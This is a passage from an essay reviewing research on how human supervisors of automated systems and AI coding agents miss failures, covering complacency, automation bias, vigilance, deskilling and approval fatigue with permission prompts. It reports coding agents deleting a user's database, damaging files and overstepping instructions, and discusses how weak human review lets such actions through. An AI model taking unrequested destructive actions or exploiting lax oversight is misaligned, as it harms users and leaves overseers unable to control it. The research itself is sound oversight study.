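In general, if *c* is the true catch rate and *r* is the share of misses that the supervisor hears about, the apparent catch rate is *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*). It equals the true rate only if the supervisor hears about every miss (or catches everything, or nothing). With *r* at one in five, it looks like this:

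| True catch rate | Apparent catch rate | Average time between reported misses |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 83% | 5.7 years |
| 75% | 94% | 11.4 years |

A supervisor who catches only a quarter of the failures thus appears to catch well over half. A real supervisor may catch fewer than 50%, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

With these numbers, it is also hard to tell whether a new habit works. Suppose the supervisor hears about a miss, starts checking differently, and improves from 50% to 75%. The chance of going ten years without another reported miss is about 41%, compared with 17% if there had been no improvement. Ten years without a reported miss would therefore be only weak evidence that the habit had helped, and a single reported miss would be only weak evidence that it had not. Many people would have dropped the habit or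 changed jobs before the ten years were up.

The example leaves out small errors, which may be far more common. If one output in 50 had a minor fault, the supervisor would come across 176 a year and get plenty of practice. How much this helps depends on whether minor and serious faults show the same signs. Grigorev's hundred unwanted resources, for example, had the same origin as the later deletion. By contrast, a reviewer who catches many spelling mistakes in a medical summary may be no better at noticing a wrong dose.

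The example also assumes that failures arrive independently and at a steady rate. But a software update can cause a dozen failures of the same kind in one week. A supervisor who catches the first would soon have several chances to apply the lesson, then perhaps none for years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

A supervisor may have once done the job by hand, and so bring skill learned under conditions that made learning easier. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes this skill. She was writing mainly about industrial plants in which people monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong.

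Her argument begins with manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. They may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

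Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, but Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that readers once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. She adds that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it works. If so, classroom lessons cannot replace the lost practice, because people without hands-on experience will not understand much of what they hear or remember it when they need it.

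Operators also need to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge observed that those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such time to prepare and must act on very little information.

Automatic control can hide the cues a supervisor would learn from. If a pipe starts to leak, a controller that holds the pressure steady will pump harder, and the reading will stay normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge calls this camouflage and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a good controller can make the environment less valid for the person watching it, because the readings become a less reliable guide to what is happening.

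The first people to supervise a newly automated plant have usually run it by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If she was right, human oversight could look adequate for the first ten or twenty years, then get worse as those people retired. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

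Bainbridge did not measure how quickly supervisors lose their skills. Her argument applies best where people have to take over in seconds. A programmer reviewing code can usually take an hour to look something up, and may still write some code by hand. Bainbridge also acknowledged that operators whose systems raise frequent alarms will get plenty of experience from normal work.

### Detecting polyps before and after AI

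Colonoscopy provides a way to measure how people perform once they are used to help from AI. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Feedback is selective here too, because a laboratory can examine what the doctor removes, but nothing alerts the doctor to an overlooked adenoma, which may be discovered years later as a tumour. Hospitals therefore track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is a useful measure of skill because adenomas are common, unlike the failures in the example above.

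Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then had the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

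The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the change, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed it.

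If AI caused the drop, it did so very quickly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. He also pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired.

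The second objection is weaker than it looks. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so the doctors may have been no busier overall. But the suspension may also have changed which patients the doctors saw. Budzyń and colleagues list it as a possible confounder, and they could not adjust for every difference between the two groups of patients.

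On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that earlier trials overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. But if the patients on the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, detection would also have fallen on days with and without AI.

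The decline was also uneven, with the largest drops at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Groups that do unusually well for a few months tend to do less well in the next few, and the researchers mention this possibility for the centres. It could explain why some groups fell further than others, but it does not easily explain the overall drop.

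The doctors also found about as many of the most dangerous growths, advanced adenomas, as before (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). But these growths were so rare that the study could have missed a real decline in detection.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Once a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning each image and more on reaching hidden folds of the bowel. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or wrong. Replying to this letter and two others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that further trials would have to determine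 whether the effect is real.

### Other studies of skill after AI use

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better after AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three did worse.

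The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% afterwards without it. The difference between the first and last rates disappeared when the researchers took account of which doctor did each procedure. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Working with AI helped these doctors while they had it, but they showed no lasting improvement.

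The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a changed habit, as Osmani proposes, better than a lost skill. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much.

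Both studies' estimates are also imprecise. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89). Both results are compatible with a 15 or 20% decline in the odds.

Other evidence leans against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI came into use, though they may have improved over that time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had AI during their training later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.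 The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in the Polish study.

These studies test whether doctors can find growths without help. A supervisor needs that ability to notice what the software has missed, but none of the studies reported the catch rate, which is the share of the software's misses that the doctor found.

### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

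Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh different views and build up knowledge. Their skills and vigilance decline, and they lose track of what the agent is doing. They then judge its work by shortcuts such as how fluent its explanations are. Newcomers may never acquire the skills, as Bainbridge feared.

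Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment, so the strength of the claim depends on the studies they cite. Some of those studies measured how people judge the output of AI systems, including the research on fluency and citations. Others measured things less closely related to oversight. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model's help showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as initial evidence, but it doesn't show that these people would be worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The evidence that it is hard to stay attentive while supervising coding agents comes partly from developers' own accounts.

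Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and overseeing the AI is only part of what they do. A programmer who stops writing code may lose skill from lack of practice, whether or not they review what the agent writes. Careful reviewing might even slow the loss. To show that overseeing itself reduces skill, researchers would have to compare people who review an agent's work with people who let it run unchecked, and later test how well both groups find errors.

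Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Selective feedback is another reason to doubt that people will adapt fully. People could learn how far to trust a search engine because they opened the pages it listed and saw which were useless. An agent can fail without the user finding out, and users cannot learn from failures they do not know about.

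The most speculative part of the argument is that training could make careful review even rarer. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They cite research showing that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, which supports one step of the loop, but they report no measurement of the whole loop. A developer could test for it by planting the same kinds of error in the work of successive versions of an agent and checking whether supervisors catch fewer of them each time.

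## How monitoring weakens when automation is reliable

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor would miss the failures that leave no sign, but people also miss many that show up on a display in front of them. In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure how many supervisors miss, using simulated cockpits in which they could make the automation fail on purpose.

### The engine-monitoring experiment

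Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave volunteers three tasks to do at once in a computer flight simulation. They did two by hand, steering a drifting marker back to its target and managing the fuel in several tanks. The third was looking after the engine gauges. An automatic monitor detected and corrected most out-of-range readings, but the volunteers had to notice and correct the ones it missed.

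Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The monitor consistently handled 14 of every 16 for some volunteers and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

Volunteers with the alternating monitor caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant one caught 33%. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. The quality of the constant monitor did not seem to matter much, since even when it missed 7 malfunctions in 16, volunteers caught few of the ones it missed. Perhaps people form a settled opinion of a monitor that behaves the same way for 20 minutes and turn their attention to other things, which is harder to do when its behavior keeps changing.

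In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure, however reliable the monitor was. So the failures were easy to see, and people missed them only when they had other work to do. Earlier researchers had found no complacency in a simulated air traffic control task, possibly because their volunteers had nothing to do but monitor. Parasuraman and Manzey looked at the wider literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and also concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

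This is a problem for anyone who uses automation to save labour. A supervisor with nothing else to do would catch most visible failures, but few employers will pay someone just to watch a machine that works. Most give the supervisor other duties or several machines to watch. The better of the two constant monitors misses 2 in 16 malfunctions, and if the supervisor catches a third of those, about 8% of all malfunctions still get through. That may be acceptable, but it is well above the near-zero rate that testing the supervisor on the gauges alone would suggest.

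The volunteers also met far more failures than most supervisors do, since even the better monitor failed 12 times an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who had all three tasks were worse at noticing the failure than people who had only the gauges, and more of them missed it when it came near the end of the session than when it came near the beginning. Anyone who missed it would have believed that the automation had worked perfectly.

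### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Researchers also ran the engine-monitoring simulation with professional pilots, who, like the volunteers, missed more failures when the monitor's reliability stayed constant.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions about their routes with controllers. An aid predicted conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. While the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict with it than without it. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less,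 which helps to explain the result.

Practice did not help either, at least in small amounts. Singh and colleagues gave people up to 60 minutes of practice on the simulated flight tasks before the automation took over the gauges, and those with more practice were just as complacent. An hour is very little, of course. The results for pilots and controllers are stronger evidence, since those people had years of experience, though it was mostly experience of flying and of separating aircraft. Few of them can have had much practice at catching the failures of the particular aid in the experiment, and nothing in the simulation told them when they had missed one. These studies therefore show that skill in the underlying job does not protect people from complacency. They leave open what years of supervising one system would do if someone reported every miss. (Training in which people see the automation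 fail has had better results than ordinary practice.)

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes another comparison of students and pilots. Victor Riley had people sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target by hand, and let them choose whether to use an automatic aid for the sorting. Students used the aid only 35% to 50% of the time, but they did not use it less after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third of them kept the aid on the whole time it was failing.

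### Looking without seeing

People can miss an automated system's failures even when they are looking straight at the relevant display. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar too little, but Duley and colleagues (1997) found that volunteers still missed the automation's failures when the engine gauges were directly in their line of sight. They had moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and laid them over the marker that the volunteers were steering.

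A volunteer who is steering a marker and believes the monitor is handling the gauges may look at a gauge that has gone out of range and not register what it means. Similarly, drivers sometimes look at a road sign and still miss the turning because they are thinking about something else.

This makes attention hard to audit. Software can record that a programmer scrolled to the bottom of a proposed change, and a hospital can record how long a scan stayed on a radiologist's screen. Such records can prove that a check failed because the person never looked, but they are much weaker evidence that a check worked.

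Reports from working pilots and controllers also suggest that competing tasks are a large part of the problem. Gawron summarises an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. The most common error was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. However, people wrote these reports about themselves, and may find it easier to say that they were busy than that they had stopped checking. In the engine-monitoring experiment, the effect appeared only when there were both a steady monitor and competing tasks, so someone who reports only one of them may be leaving out the other.

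### The engine fire that was not there

Complacency mostly leads to omission errors. Automation bias can also lead people to act on false information. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator alone. The automated warning display reported an engine fire. No other instrument showed signs of one, but every pilot shut the engine down.

The pilots had said in a questionnaire that a message of this kind would not be enough on its own to establish that there was a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine and then hears about the mistake can learn to check the other instruments first, but not if they are convinced that they did check and that the instruments agreed.

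Pilots who always shut down the engine at once may do better over a career than those who stop to look for confirmation, because an engine fire is dangerous, false warnings are rare, and an airliner can fly with one engine off. The same reasoning does not excuse the students in Skitka's experiment, who followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions when they could have checked their own gauges in a moment.

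Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams show it as well as individuals. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires includes remaining vigilant to automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, that requirement is hard to meet. A supervisor can know what automation bias is and still follow a wrong instruction, just as Mosier's pilots knew that one message was not enough but acted on it anyway.

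### Long watches and rare targets

Two older findings about attention make the supervisor's position worse, and neither depends on automation.

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock face with a pointer that moved in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they have found it in many other dull tasks.

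The engine-monitoring experiment suggests that complacency is different from a decline in vigilance. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges had the duller job and should have suffered more from a decline in vigilance, yet they were the ones who caught nearly everything. Mackworth's observers had to detect a faint, brief signal, whereas a gauge that is out of range stays there for several seconds. A real supervisor may face both problems, because other work can divert their attention and a long shift can weaken it.

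People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among overlapping objects on a cluttered background, a task that resembles screening luggage by X-ray. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people gave up searching sooner when they expected to find nothing.

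Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand. Someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may press the "no" key while noticing the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones in their version of the task. Wolfe's group later allowed corrections in a task with more complicated images and found that most of the misses remained, so slips probably explain only some of them.

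Professionals show the effect as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a screening clinic's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Years of looking for a rare target had not removed the effect, and may even have taught these doctors not to expect cancer.

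Part of the rise in misses would occur even if the searcher reasoned perfectly. Suppose a luggage screener's impression of how dangerous each bag is can be expressed as a score. Harmless bags score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the screener stops every bag above some cut-off. If *p* is the share of bags that are dangerous, the cut-off that produces the fewest errors is 1.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/3. When half of the bags are dangerous, the cut-off is 1.5, and the screener misses about 7% of the dangerous ones. When one in a hundred is dangerous, the cut-off is about 3.03, and the screener misses 51% of the dangerous ones.

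Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags are dangerous. The screener with the higher cut-off misses 51 of them and stops 12 harmless bags. With the lower cut-off, the screener would miss 7 and stop about 660 harmless bags. The higher cut-off leads to far fewer errors overall, but to over seven times as many misses, which are the errors airports employ screeners to prevent. It is the right choice only if stopping a harmless bag is as bad as missing a bomb. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off for rare targets falls back to 1.5.

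People seem to adjust to the frequency of targets without being told to. Adjusting to the consequences of a miss is harder, because a security screener sees the consequences of false alarms every hour, in queues and irritated passengers, but may never see those of a miss.

### Whether it is rational to look less

The psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) argued that much of the research had not shown complacency. A person with three tasks can look at only one thing at a time, so even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a gauge goes wrong. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the person was monitoring too little. Even an ideal observer would rarely look at a system that rarely fails, so a researcher would have to work out how often that observer would look at each display and then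 show that people looked less often.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that one output in 5,000 is seriously wrong, that a check costs a dollar of the supervisor's time, and that a check catches half of the bad outputs. Catching one then takes 10,000 checks on average, so checking is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs more than $10,000, and many failures cost less. A supervisor who stops checking such a system may be making a sensible decision, and it would be unfair to call it complacency after something goes wrong.

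The argument does not easily explain the volunteers whose monitor missed 7 malfunctions in every 16. A display that needs attention every minute or two should be checked often, and volunteers with the alternating monitor did all three tasks and still caught most of the failures. But the researchers did not calculate the ideal pattern of checking, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was a mistake and how much was a reasonable choice to put steering first.

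Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured which readings people looked at while diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. For each fault, they worked out which readings a person would need to look at to verify the aid's diagnosis. On average, participants looked at fewer readings than that. This is a better measure of complacency than missed failures, because it shows insufficient checking even when the aid was right. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, though, since a diagnosis may not be worth verifying completely if the aid is nearly always correct.

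Another difficulty for the claim that sparse monitoring is rational is that the supervisor has to know how often the system fails, which they learn largely from the failures they catch. Suppose again that a supervisor hears about one in five of the failures they miss. If they catch 50% of failures, they find out about 60% in total (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). If they relax and catch 10%, they find out about 28% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). The system now seems to fail less than half as often as before, although nothing about it has changed, so checking it seems even less worthwhile. A supervisor could respond rationally to what they see at each stage and still end up checking far too little.

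Monitoring less closely may be rational for the supervisor but bad for everyone else. A programmer who approves a change without checking it carefully saves time, but the company or its customers bear most of the loss if the change is faulty.

### Complacency as a label

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents, has a more basic objection to the idea of complacency. In 2004, he and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. Investigators find that a pilot failed to notice something, say that the pilot was complacent, and cite the failure to notice as their evidence, so no observation could prove them wrong.

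The definition that Gawron quotes from the aviation incident database describes complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful because they assume, without good reason, that all is well with the system. But an investigator can't observe self-satisfaction, and usually decides that the assumption was unjustified because an accident followed.

Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have not helped much. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, with items such as whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. In a study of 40 students that Gawron describes, those with high scores were worse at monitoring an automated system, but they were also worse at a tracking task that they did by hand, where complacency about automation could not have been a factor. Scores were strongly correlated with proneness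 to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as not noticing road signs (0.71). The questionnaire may simply identify people who find it hard to concentrate.

Dekker's criticism applies more to accident reports than to laboratory experiments, which measure complacency as a difference between groups. People catch fewer of the same failures when the automation's reliability is constant than when it varies, and the difference goes away when they have no other task. The results could have come out differently, and they did with the earlier air traffic control task. The criticism also matters in practice, because when an investigation concludes that a supervisor was complacent, the obvious lesson is to be more careful. That advice doesn't help the supervisor decide where to look next time or which other duties to drop.

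### Approving a coding agent's requests

Supervising coding agents has become more like answering a long series of yes-or-no questions. Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's database, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests and that all the clicking leads to approval fatigue. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

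Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. The researchers warn against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to get on with the job.

Many users avoid the questions entirely. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, as Grigorev's were. OpenAI has seen the same thing with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of the company's own users allowed every command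 beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions went through under automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do (some cases fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

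Few of these cases appear to involve someone reading a clear warning and ignoring it. The users who had turned on automatic approval were no longer supervising individual actions, and the others could not have learned what the command would do by reading it, however carefully. A collection of accidents also can't show how often review worked, because nobody reports the file losses it prevented.

### What an approval rate cannot show

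A 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people are not reading the requests, because nearly all of the requests may deserve approval. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user turns down 3% of the harmless ones because they would rather do the job another way. That user would approve 97.0% of all requests if they caught none of the dangerous ones, and 96.9% if they caught every one.

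One real example is OpenAI's automated reviewer, a separate AI agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of real requests but denied 90.3% of a set of artificial requests in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A high approval rate by itself therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is approving requests without checking them.

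For the same reason, it's hard to interpret the rise from 93% to 97% at Anthropic. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic points out that people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. They probably do, but people can also reject a plan because they have a better idea, so the two rates would differ even if users read everything with equal care.

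Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous requests by giving a coding task to 1,053 paid professional testers who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

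The decline during a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue, and it is steeper than the one Mackworth found. But unless the dangerous command appeared at random points, some of the decline may have another cause, because testers who click quickly get through more requests and read them less carefully. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, a bias would have to be very large for a good catch rate to be measured as 13.6%.

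The testers would also have added little to the automated check. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused 6 of those, or about 5%. Blocking every command that either auto mode or a tester refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Research on rare targets suggests that a person who saw only the few requests the software flagged as suspicious might do much better.

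Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who choose it may be doing more dangerous work.

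People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually caught about 60% of these overreaching actions, letting through 96 of 238.

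The two catch rates, 60% and 13.6%, come from different kinds of people and different kinds of error, so no single factor explains the gap, but it is in the direction we would expect from the older research. Yan's participants only had to supervise, they made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish and saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is much closer to what a programmer faces at work.

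Yan's results also raise doubt about whether fatigue is the main problem. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose "ask". Because some actions fell outside the four categories, they answered about 11 requests on average instead of 18, and should have been less tired. Yet they let through about 60% of the actions that overstepped, compared with 40% for people who answered every request, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan compared whole designs and can't say which feature was responsible, but cutting the number of requests did not by itself make people better at judging the rest.

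## What supervisors do after they see the system fail

A supervisor who notices a failure, or hears about one later, has to decide how much less to trust the system and for which tasks. Some people lower their trust too little, as Grigorev did when he trusted his coding agent again within about an hour of having to stop it. Others stop using a system that still does the job better than they can.

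*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that affects how far people rely on automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the kind of case at hand. A radiologist with calibrated trust in image-reading software relies on it for the kinds of tumour it detects well and looks harder for the kinds it tends to miss.

### How trust falls and recovers

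Some of the earliest measurements come from *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), in which people repeatedly ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between manual and automatic control. Their trust in the automatic controllers fell when the plant developed a fault and came back gradually over later runs.

Lee and Moray summarised this in an equation in which trust after each run depends on trust after the previous run, how well the plant has performed, and whether it has had a fault. Recovery is slow because trust depends on its earlier level. For instance, if 60% of a drop carried over from each run to the next, about 8% would remain after five faultless runs (0.6⁵).

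An operator who trusts a controller less may watch it more closely or stop using it. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation: Part II*, found signs of both. Operators did the job by hand when they distrusted the automation, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Lee and Moray proposed that people choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the controller against their confidence in themselves. Lee pursued the idea in four experiments for his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. On this account, an operator who is sure of running the pumps well by hand may switch the controller off after a fault and so learn nothing more about how it fails, while a less confident colleague leaves it on.

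### The first failure

People may handle a trusted system's first failure worse than its later ones. This first-failure effect would make sense, since before then they have had no reason to expect a failure and may not know what one looks like. Some experiments have found a clear effect, while others have found little or none.

The effect is hard to measure because each person has only one first failure. If 24 people take part and half catch it, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect or find one that isn't there. The first failure also comes when people have had the least practice, so they might do better at later ones without having learned anything about failures in particular.

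A failure that nobody notices can't change anyone's expectations. The volunteers whose engine monitor had constant reliability missed most of its failures. Someone who has missed ten failures without finding out may expect the eleventh no more than they expected the first.

### Giving up a better system

People can also learn too much from an error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, with a bonus that depended on the accuracy of the chosen forecasts. In some experiments, the task was to predict how well business school applicants would do. People who had seen how the algorithm's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

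Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake. Participants also thought human forecasters were better than the algorithm at learning from their mistakes. That could be a good reason to forgive a person but not an algorithm, if people learned enough from their mistakes to eventually outperform it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. It also cites a survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt, in which many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer errors. Better-run firms may be more likely to adopt algorithms, so the survey doesn't show how much the other firms lost by not using them.

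By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them sharply after seeing an error.

People are not always lenient towards humans, either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who sometimes overlooked an invalid course. Participants trusted the adviser less after this mistake, even though every final schedule was correct. When an AI assistant visibly corrected the mistake, participants did not trust the assistant more.

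### How much one failure should count

To judge whether someone has changed their mind too much or too little, researchers need a standard. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use one based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

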